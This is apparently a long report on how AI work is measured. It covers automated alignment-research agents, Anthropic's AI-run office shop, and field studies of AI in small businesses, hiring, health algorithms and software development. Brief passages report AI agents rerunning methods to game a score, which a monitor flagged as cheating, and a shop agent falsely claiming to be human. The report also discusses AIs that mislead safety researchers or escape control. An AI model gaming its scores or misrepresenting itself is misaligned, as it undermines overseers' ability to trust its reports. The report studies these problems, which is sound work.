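In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, inventing facts, and agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each behaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one processor, and received a score based on three to five benchmarks.

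The researchers designed the score to discourage narrow fixes. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is 0.

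For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents reduced these behaviours but did not eliminate them. In later tests of the setup on sycophancy (agreeing with the user), the complete system closed 23% to 29% of the gap.

As a side effect, the reported methods also lowered the instruction-following score in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but their check could miss a fall of up to about 11 to 13 points in this score. Any one of the falls could be due to chance, but if the ten results were independent and training had no effect, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. This looks like the multitask problem, because a quality that the check protected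 only loosely got worse.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the people had to submit their ideas without testing and improving them, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would still look about 8 points better than average. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

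A monitoring system flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In most of these cases, the agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. The reported results don't include any of the 39.

### What the agents had to work with

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A paper good enough for a leading conference | A higher PGR | A higher combined benchmark score |
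| Feedback during the work | Reviews by AI models | A score, as often as the agents wanted | A score for every trained model |
| Starting material | The question and some background | Working code for earlier methods and a direction for each agent | A survey of earlier research, the names of the benchmarks and the starting scores |
| Agents | One lead agent that could call on helpers | Nine in parallel | Five in parallel |
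| Time | Six days | Five days | Up to two days |

The studies in the first and third columns both used Claude Opus 4.8, so a better model can't explain the difference between them. A larger budget for the model can't explain it either. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than a third of what Kirgis and colleagues made available.

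The score probably explains much of the difference, because it reduces the need for good judgement. Suppose an agent can't tell which of its ideas are promising, and each has a 2% chance of being very good. If it has to choose one idea and develop it into a paper, it succeeds 2% of the time, but if it can try 150 ideas and use a score to identify the good ones, it finds at least one 95% of the time. Wen and colleagues similarly ask whether this kind of research needs taste at all or just a wide variety of attempts.

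A series of rejections is much less informative, even with comments. The studies also differ in other ways, including the number of agents and the amount of working code at the start. A cleaner experiment would give the same agents the same question twice, once with a score and once without.

People had also done much of the difficult thinking before the scored experiments began. They had chosen the problem, decided what would count as progress, and tried to remove obvious shortcuts from the data. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that proposing research directions was the only meaningful role people had played in the weak-to-strong study. Chen and colleagues later ran a closely related test, starting 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and letting the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well.

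So the agents may no longer need people to suggest methods, at least for raising an already defined score. But in the shadow evaluations, the agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question and when a result was worth publishing, and they did this badly.

### The dispute about alignment research

Alignment researchers disagree about how much of their work resembles the scored experiments. Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* makes the optimistic case. Leike, a co-author of the weak-to-strong study, accepts that alignment research as a whole is a fuzzy task, and says his team at Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 despite working on them for much of the year. But researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas, including weak-to-strong training, and he thinks carefully refined rubrics could measure it in others.

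In Leike's experience, decisions that depend on taste take up "only a very small fraction" of research time. If models have poor taste, he suggests training them on examples of good taste, letting them try many ideas and filtering the findings, or having them replicate the most interesting results many times. If decisions that depend on taste take 5% of the time and AI does everything else instantly, research can go up to 20 times faster. If they take 30%, it can go about three times faster.

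This calculation assumes that people can find the decisions that need judgement and make those themselves. In a reply to Leike's post, Jacob Pfau argues that such decisions occur throughout the research process. An agent that writes code for an experiment also has to decide what to plot and which patterns to mention, and people can't realistically check every such choice. The shadow evaluations support his argument. In both projects, a seemingly routine decision to drop a hypothesis after a small test largely determined the result. The share of time spent on judgement is therefore a poor measure of its importance.

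Pfau also worries that AI systems doing research will all make the same mistakes. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of going wrong through bad judgement. Three independent teams would all go wrong less than 1% of the time, but three copies of a model with the same bad habit would all go wrong close to 20% of the time. Replicating a result many times, as Leike suggests, would do little about a shared habit.

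Some evidence suggests that using models from several developers may provide less independence than one would hope. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic approach. In the alarm project, GPT-5.6 Sol repeated most of Claude Opus 4.8's failures, although a different company had built it.

Pfau also co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which argues that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment without intending to deceive anyone. People make systematic mistakes when they judge fuzzy work, so they would miss some errors. Even if the individual findings were correct, the overall conclusion drawn from them could be too confident, and a company might then release a dangerous system in good faith.

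Waiting makes some work easier to judge. If a strategy paper makes predictions, people can compare them with events six months later. But experts who disagree about whether a line of research will make future AI systems safe may still disagree two years later, because nothing has happened to settle the question. A company can learn from a failed product and try again, but it may not get another attempt if an AI system escapes human control.

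In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith proposes a middle course, which is to automate empirical alignment research first and use it to test and improve how people evaluate AI work. Carlsmith also considers the harder case in which the AIs doing the research deliberately mislead people. The proposal is attractive because it begins where feedback is good. Its success depends on whether evaluation methods that work on questions with known answers also work on questions without them, which is another version of the transfer problem.

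One reader of the essay was more pessimistic, commenting that capabilities research might always be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating the latter. The reader's reason was that capabilities research can ultimately be judged by simple measures such as revenue, while alignment depends on fallible human judgement. Chen and colleagues also worry that some alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes them slow to study.

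Leike seems right that agents can already speed up research on specific, measurable failures. Pfau's objections matter most when judging whether a system as a whole is safe to release. That judgment depends on which failures people thought to measure, and high benchmark scores give little information about problems nobody has noticed.

### A shop run by an AI

A business seems easier to score than research because its accounts show a profit or a loss. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. According to the instructions quoted in Simon Willison's post on *Project Vend*, the agent's task was to "generate profits", and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

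The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose what to stock, looked for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers over the company's chat system. People delivered the goods and filled the shelves. Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before placing an order. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

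Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. Its prices rose and the waits it promised became longer, but both were more realistic. Adding a separate agent to design and order custom clothing also seems to have helped, partly because each agent then had a clear job.

A third agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. It set targets such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back to it. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which could easily cost more than the discounts had. A full refund on a $20 item costs the shop as much as ten 10% discounts on items at that price.

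The new manager also approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have made money despite the manager. The manager and the agent it supervised used the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses, as Catalini and colleagues would predict when an AI supervises a copy of itself.

The agents also missed legal problems. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them act more like a friend who wants to be nice than like a business owner.

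It's hard to tell which changes made the shop profitable. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the newer models, instructions, tools and roles were introduced together. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, also grew tired of pressing for discounts. Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system in their newsroom, and the reporters found new ways to get things for free.

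### Why profit is only a partial metric

The onion contract might have made money, and so might hiring a guard for less than the minimum wage. A score based on profit alone would reward both decisions until a court or a regulator intervened. The owner could add a rule against breaking the law, but neither agent had recognised that the law applied.

Profit also depends on what the accounts include, and leaving out people's work can make an agent look successful when it is losing money. Suppose a shop like this earns $200 in a week, but people spend 10 hours stocking shelves and fixing the agent's mistakes. If their time is worth $40 an hour, counting it turns the $200 profit into a $200 loss.

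The owner may not want the highest possible profit. A company that puts a fridge in its lunchroom might prefer cheap snacks and contented employees, and would be happy to break even. Many of Claudius's worst decisions gave customers a bargain. Measuring by profit counts every discount as a loss, even one that keeps a good customer.

Even when profit is the right goal, it arrives too late and depends on too many things to guide individual decisions. One bulk order can make a bad week look good, and a refund policy that keeps customers coming back may look like a mistake for months. A simulation avoids some of these problems because it can run the same business many times. IntuitionLabs reports that some models build up substantial wealth over a simulated year in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business. But a simulated customer will do something unusual, such as propose an illegal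 onion contract, only if a designer has thought of it.

Running a real shop helped find mistakes that nobody would have thought to test for. This one shop was also enough to show that an AI agent can handle much of a small shop's routine work, but it can't show how often AI-run shops would make money or which improvements to copy. To find that out, Anthropic would need perhaps a few dozen similar shops, with the AI chief executive assigned at random to half of them, and would have to decide beforehand how to count refunds, staff time and unhappy customers.

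## Field evidence from firms and public services

Several research teams have studied the use of AI across many businesses or among many people in one organisation, and some assigned it at random. In most of these studies, AI advises or assists people who stay in charge. Each team had to choose what to measure, such as profit, time in a job or lines of code, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

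### Business advice judged by profit

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They gave a randomly chosen group an AI business assistant based on GPT-4, a model from 2023, and compared that group's revenues and profits with those of the other owners. Running a business involves many open-ended problems, and by measuring profit the researchers avoided having to judge each piece of advice separately.

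The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no clear average effect. But the AI assistant lowered the performance of businesses that had been doing badly by nearly 10%, while those that had been doing well may have gained over 15%. Owners in the two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the difference seems to come from which suggestions they acted on.

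In the earlier delegation example, a checker caught every bad result. Here the owners checked the advice themselves, and the weaker owners seem to have been worse at telling which advice suited their business. A newer model might give better advice, but its bad advice might also be more convincing.

The experiment found no clear average effect, but it could have missed one because profits vary a lot between small businesses for reasons unrelated to AI. If half of the 640 owners had the assistant and the researchers compared one profit figure per business, they would have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 0.22 standard deviations. Data from before the experiment can help them detect smaller effects, but they could still miss a modest benefit.

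As with the AI-run shop, profit can leave out people's time, in this case the owner's. Profit also rises when a shop takes customers from the one next door, although this adds little to the town's income.

### Hiring judged by who stays

Managers often disagree about who is the best candidate for a job, but they can count how many new employees are still there some months later. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, describes a large experiment by Jabarian and Henkel that measured outcomes like this. The researchers randomly assigned 67,056 of the job applications a firm received to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Among the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a person or to AI, AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention than human interviews did.

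Human recruiters still evaluated the candidates and decided whom to hire. The experiment therefore shows that AI can collect useful information for a hiring decision, which is a much narrower task than making the decision.

More offers could just mean that the AI interviews made candidates look better. Retention is a useful check, because people who were wrong for the job would probably leave sooner, but the result depends on how the researchers calculate it. If two groups have the same number of applicants, 100 people from one and 120 from the other start work, and 80% of the starters in each group stay, then 80 and 96 people remain. Retention is 20% higher in the second group as a share of all applicants, but the same in both groups as a share of those who started.

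Retention also doesn't measure how well people work. *Better Together* (2025), another field experiment on AI interviews, measures how many candidates pass later interviews and how many have a new job on LinkedIn five months later, but it has no data on retention or productivity after hiring. The AI interviews did produce some information that a CV lacks. In one part of the study, about 21% of the candidates who completed the interview had listed a required technical skill, such as JavaScript, that the AI then rated as "Not Familiar".

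*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) compares a metric with managers' judgement more directly. It covers 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. The firms introduced the test at different times in 131 locations, so the researchers could compare locations that already had it with those that didn't. New employees stayed about 15% longer at locations with the test.

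Managers could overrule the test. Among managers with similar applicants, people hired by those who overruled it more often left sooner. Overruling the test could improve hiring, because managers meet the candidates and may notice things it misses. But if managers had overruled it only when they knew better, the people hired by those who did so more often should have stayed at least as long as other managers' hires.

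The managers might have been choosing more productive people who left earlier. The researchers checked this with data on output per hour, which some of the firms recorded, and concluded that it was unlikely to explain the result. So this is fairly good evidence that an imperfect metric can beat a manager's judgement.

The study is weaker evidence that firms should never let managers overrule a test. It compares managers who overruled the test more often with those who did so less often, so some individual exceptions may have been good. The jobs also suit a test unusually well, since a firm hires many people for similar work and soon finds out how long they stay. A company that hires one head of support every five years can't check a test this way.

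### A health programme that predicted cost instead of need

Hospitals can do a lot of harm with a metric that looks reasonable. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so software selects the patients who seem to need them most.

In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used algorithm with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme. The software prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th percentile.

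Cost was a convenient proxy for need. Insurers already record it, sicker people usually cost more, and one of the programme's aims was to save money. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Poverty can make it harder to reach a doctor or take time off work, even for someone with insurance, and distrust and discrimination can also reduce the care people receive. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately will therefore give Black patients lower scores, on average, than equally ill White patients.

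The algorithm predicted costs well, as it was designed to do. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so comparing predicted costs with actual costs would have revealed little sign of bias. More data or a better model wouldn't have fixed the problem, because even a perfect prediction of cost would be a biased measure of need.

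The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with patients' health. At the score needed to qualify automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

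A real algorithm can't do this because it can't know illness in advance. So the researchers also trained new algorithms on the same kind of data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic illnesses that flared up. The change made the algorithm somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, and the highest-risk group's share of all costs fell from 16.5% to 12.1%. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that moving away from predictions based only on future cost reduced the bias by 84%.

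Doctors made many of the final decisions, so they could have corrected the algorithm. The table compares actual enrolment with what it would have been under other rules.

| How the programme chooses patients | Share who are Black |
|---|---|
| Actual enrolment, including doctors' decisions | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| The most predicted illnesses among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
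| The highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% |
| The most predicted illnesses overall | 29.2% |

The doctors' decisions raised the share by less than a percentage point compared with random choice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing a better target mattered much more than having a doctor review the scores. Like the Kenyan owners and the hiring managers, the doctors were a weak safeguard, although each group may have had different information and reasons for its choices.

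The number of chronic illnesses is also only a proxy. It counts a mild illness the same as a severe one, and people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. These results make the finding of bias much more secure, but they don't show which patients would benefit most from the programme. Health systems assume that the sickest patients will, and the study didn't test this.

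The proxy already differed from what people wanted, and the algorithm reproduced that difference for every patient. Unlike in reward hacking and the multitask model, nobody changed their behaviour to raise a score.

### How fast developers worked and how fast they thought they worked

Software seems easier to measure. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR experiment in which 16 developers completed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

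The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Afterward, they thought it had shortened them by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer. For a task that takes two hours without AI, that means an expected time of about 91 minutes, a later estimate of 96 and an actual time of 143.

Time is easy to measure, yet these people misjudged how much of it they had spent on work they had just done. Their mistake is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them, especially when the benefit is harder to measure than time. It is much weaker evidence about today's tools, which are far more capable than those of early 2025.

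Time to finish also depends on the kind of task. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex programming task and estimated that AI reduced their time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. A set task makes people easier to compare, but it leaves out much of their normal work. In both experiments, completion time doesn't measure how much effort people put in or how easy the code will be to change a year later.

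METR (2026) tried to update its result with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, starting in August 2025. The ten developers from the first experiment now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers even these results unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part chose not to submit some tasks for the same reason, so the experiment missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to join.

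This kind of selection can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks. AI makes no difference to six of them and reduces the other four to 24 minutes each, saving 6.4 of the 20 hours, or 32%. If the developer submits only the six tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the experiment will show no saving.

Other changes in how developers worked made even time harder to define. Some worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and had trouble saying how long the first task had taken. Others used AI for a different kind of task, or added more tests and documentation than they would have without it. METR thinks developers were probably faster by early 2026, but it can't say by how much.

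Asking people directly gives much larger numbers. Respondents to a later METR survey (2026) reported that AI had made them faster by a median of three times, but that the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. Both answers can be honest, because someone who uses AI to build a chart in one hour instead of three has tripled their speed, but the chart may have been worth only an hour of their time. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong developers had been in the first experiment.

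### A company that doubled its code changes

Firms that don't trust impressions can count finished work. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The measure was *merged pull requests* per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging it adds the change to the product.

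*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not account for the whole increase, because output might have risen anyway as the company changed.

To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers measured how much each developer's output changed after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change in other developers' output over the same months. The method works if the two groups' output would have changed by the same amount without AI.

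| What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Merged requests per engineer, including months with none | 2.31 times |
| Requests per active developer, merged or not | 2.09 times |
| Each developer's output before and after using AI | 1.72 times |
| The same, with colleagues in the same month as a comparison | 1.46 times |

The company more than met its target, but the researchers' main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods estimated the average effect of starting to use AI at about 14% and 18%, compared with 42% from the simplest version. The researchers think the stricter methods underestimate the effect when the benefit grows over time.

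A public target also gives engineers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and output barely changed when the target was announced but rose after each developer adopted AI. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. New features and bug fixes increased faster than the total. This is good evidence that people were doing more work, but it doesn't show how much the work was worth, and some of the extra bug fixes may have repaired faults in AI-written code.

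Total code review requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of human reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so there were about twice as many requests per reviewer. The share of requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 requests the company had before, it now had 310. The number that people reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, but the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The share of requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

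The count of merged requests didn't reflect any of this. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But faults can take longer to appear, and code can work while becoming harder to maintain. The company has an accurate count of its output but knows much less about whether it can safely keep reviewing code this way.

The company was also especially well suited to AI. It put no limit on spending for AI tools, and much of its code was new. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect could have been due to chance. A bank with 30-year-old software would probably not see the same gain.

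### From lines of code to apps that people use

More code changes don't necessarily mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who had just started using an AI tool with similar developers who had been active in the same week a year earlier.

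The study covers tools that complete a line of code as someone types, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that carry out a task on their own. The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of code changes, and a release is a version of the software packaged for people to use.

| What the researchers counted | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside a developer | All three kinds of tool together |
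|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | 1.3 times |

The last column adds up effects from different groups and periods, so it is only a rough total. Agents that work alone can't publish a release, so they add nothing to the last row.

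Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think that people slow the later stages. Someone still has to review the changes, fit them together and decide when the product is ready. AI may write more code than a task needs, which would inflate the number of lines, but that can't easily explain the gap between commits and releases.

They express this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Their estimates correspond to a formula like this one:

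$$Y = \left(0.75\,X^{-3} + 0.25\,H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Here $X$ is the output of the previous stage, $H$ is human effort at this stage and $Y$ is the result. All three start at 1. If AI makes $X$ very large but $H$ stays at 1, the first term almost disappears and $Y$ can't rise above about 1.59, so an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by at most about 59%.

The limit gets tighter at each later stage. Autocomplete raised the number of lines of code to 3.28 times its earlier level. Applying the formula once for each of the five rows below that one in the table predicts 9% more releases, close to the 10% the researchers measured. The formula still predicts only about 9% more releases if the amount of code is unlimited. The close fit isn't strong evidence for the model, because the researchers chose its numbers to match these results. But the model shows how a large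 gain in one part of a job can make little difference to the whole.

Agents that work alongside developers raised releases by 20%, more than this limit allows. The researchers attribute this to the agents also helping with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. If so, better agents could keep narrowing the gap between writing code and releasing it.

Some of the gap could arise because each release counts once, whether it contains a single repair or ten new features. A team that puts more into each release would look less productive than it is. Releases also take time, so some of the extra code may not have reached users within 30 weeks.

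The researchers therefore looked at app stores as well. The number of new apps on Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months didn't rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Total use of new apps on Google's store and new Chrome extensions didn't rise either.

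This may mean that many of the new apps aren't very good. But people have limited time to look for apps, so a good new one could go unnoticed. Usage figures don't show which explanation is right. They also leave out software that companies build for their own staff, where AI may be saving a lot of work.

The two studies of coding tools also differ on why gains grow. In the study by He and colleagues, output rose as each developer gained experience with AI, though the researchers couldn't separate this from improvements in the models. Demirer and colleagues found that gains among the earliest users of one agent, Claude Code, rose sharply after a better model came out. They think better models explain most of the growth. Neither study shows which explanation is right, which matters to a company deciding whether to pay for training or wait for the next model.

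### Choosing what to count

Demirer and colleagues say there is "no consensus measure" of productivity in software development. Automated tests don't provide one, because they can show whether a change works as intended but not whether a developer spent the month on the right changes.

The best measure depends on the decision someone is making. A company planning how many reviewers it needs should look at pull requests, which rose 2.5 times in the GitHub study. If it wants to promise customers more frequent updates, the 30% increase in releases is more useful. An investor who expects more apps to attract more users should look at usage, which hasn't risen. A headline giving only the 180% increase in commits, though correct, would mislead both the company and the investor.

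Measures closer to what people ultimately want tend to be harder to interpret. Lines of code can be counted immediately, but nobody wants them for their own sake. Profit is much closer to what an owner wants, but the Kenyan experiment couldn't detect an average effect on it.

A second measure can help if it would reveal the most likely way the first could mislead. Hoffman and colleagues checked output per hour because managers might have been accepting lower retention to get better workers. In the health study, comparing cost with illness revealed a bias that comparing predicted cost with actual cost would have missed. When the software company set its target for merged requests, it could also have set a minimum share of changes for people to review. It would still have had to decide how much delay it would accept to keep that share high.

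## How organisations decide to deploy AI without a success metric

Many companies are expanding their use of AI agents although they cannot trace an effect on their profits. For *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was using agents beyond experiments and pilots, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Only 37% of all respondents said AI had added to their organisation's operating profit. IT Brief Australia reported a 2025 figure of 39%, but a two-point change could easily be due to chance.

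The 40% figure covers agents in large organisations, while the 37% covers any kind of AI in organisations of every size, so the survey doesn't show that companies with agents earn nothing from them. The survey also records what respondents believe, and there is no good metric for separating AI's effect on a year's profit from everything else that affected it.

McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, which is a reason for caution about its account of what successful companies do. The report classes 92 respondents as "high performers" because they credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit and call its value significant. They are twice as likely as others to say their organisation has a defined process for measuring AI's impact. Measuring may well help, but a company with no such process would find it hard to credit AI with 5% of its profit, so it would rarely qualify as a high performer.

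### What the builders of agents do

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues asked people who build agents how they decide whether an agent is good enough. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses. Their main results use the 86 responses about agents that already had real users, either in full operation or in a pilot.

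| Practice | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| An AI judge checks it | 52% | 31 survey answers |
| Fixed rules check it | 42% | 31 survey answers |
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| The agent follows a workflow that people laid out in advance | 80% | 20 interviewed teams |
| The team has no benchmark for its agent | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |

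The 74% comes from only 31 answers, so even with a random sample the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited people through their own networks, a summit on agents and an online course. Respondents could also choose several methods, so the figure shows how many teams use human checks but doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that they "depend primarily" on them.

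Of the 20 teams interviewed, those that build coding agents can compile the code and run tests, but most of the others have no quick way to check their agents' work. One team's agent helps clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval, and the team learns about mistakes only when they cost money or delay a patient's approval. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sealed test environment with rigorous automated checks. This is a single case, but it suggests that teams give agents more freedom where tests are good. Teams also gave reasons other than a missing metric for restricting their agents, such as complicated problems, unpredictable planning and the need for speed.

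Fourteen of these 20 teams use a standard model without further training, and only one uses a model trained by reinforcement learning. The teams find training laborious, and they have to repeat it when a new version of the model comes out. So most companies that deploy AI find it hard to judge the work without a metric, but they leave the difficulty of training models for such work to the developers.

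### Handing over the parts that people can check

The most obvious way to deal with a job that has no metric is to give the AI only the parts that have one. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said that they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. (That was the lowest of five possible answers in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, so it includes people who would hand over nothing.)

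The engineers repeatedly mentioned ease of checking when they explained their choices. One said that Claude was excellent wherever "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort", the same comparison that decided the earlier delegation example. People mostly kept high-level design for themselves, along with decisions that depend on taste or on knowing the organisation.

Besides work that was easy to check, engineers handed over work that was boring, self-contained or unimportant, and they kept tasks that would take longer to explain than to do. Some preferred to use Claude outside their own expertise, where they were less able to notice a mistake. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would have seen the problem.

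Design and planning also rose from 1% to 10% of the staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in six months, although nobody had invented a metric for good design. Many said their trust grew with use, and one compared it to relying on Google Maps first for unfamiliar routes and later for the daily commute. A good record can replace individual checks if failures would have been noticed. But bad software design may go unnoticed for a year, much longer than a bad route that makes a driver late.

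These accounts come from employees of the company that sells Claude and describe models from mid-2025. Anthropic later analysed a wider set of Claude Code sessions and found a similar division of labour: people make most decisions about what to do, and Claude makes most decisions about how to do it. The analysis counts a session as successful if the person got what they set out to get, with evidence such as passing tests. It therefore measures how well Claude carried out the plan, but not whether the plan was good.

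In the support department, an AI could check the rota and the salaries while a manager decides how to divide up the staff. Dividing the work this way is a sensible place to start, but it limits the savings. If the checkable parts take up 30% of the manager's time, even a perfect AI can't save more than 30% of it. The manager also has to make sure the parts fit together.

A preference for checkable tasks can also determine which benefits a company pursues. In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 80% of respondents gave higher productivity as a reason for building an agent, and only 12% gave lower risk. Pan and colleagues point out that a team can measure time saved almost immediately but needs much longer to show that a risk has fallen. Some of the neglected uses may be worth more than the popular ones.

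### Asking a person to sign off

A company can also let the AI do the whole task and have a person approve the result. In one of the interviewed teams, an agent suggests how to fix a problem with a live computer system and an engineer decides whether to go ahead. Someone with experience can then catch a mistake before it does harm, and can respond to things that nobody thought to put in a rubric. Requiring approval also makes clear who is responsible.

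Reading every output takes a lot of time, so some teams have an AI judge rate its confidence in each one. Experts then review the outputs with low ratings and a random sample of the rest. Only the random sample can reveal bad outputs that the judge rated highly. Suppose 900 outputs get high ratings, 45 of them are bad, and an expert reads 90 of the 900, chosen at random. The expert should find four or five bad ones, which is enough to alert the company to the problem, but about 40 bad outputs still go out.

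Human approval is harder to maintain when AI produces work faster than people can read it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. The software company that doubled its code changes had the same problem.

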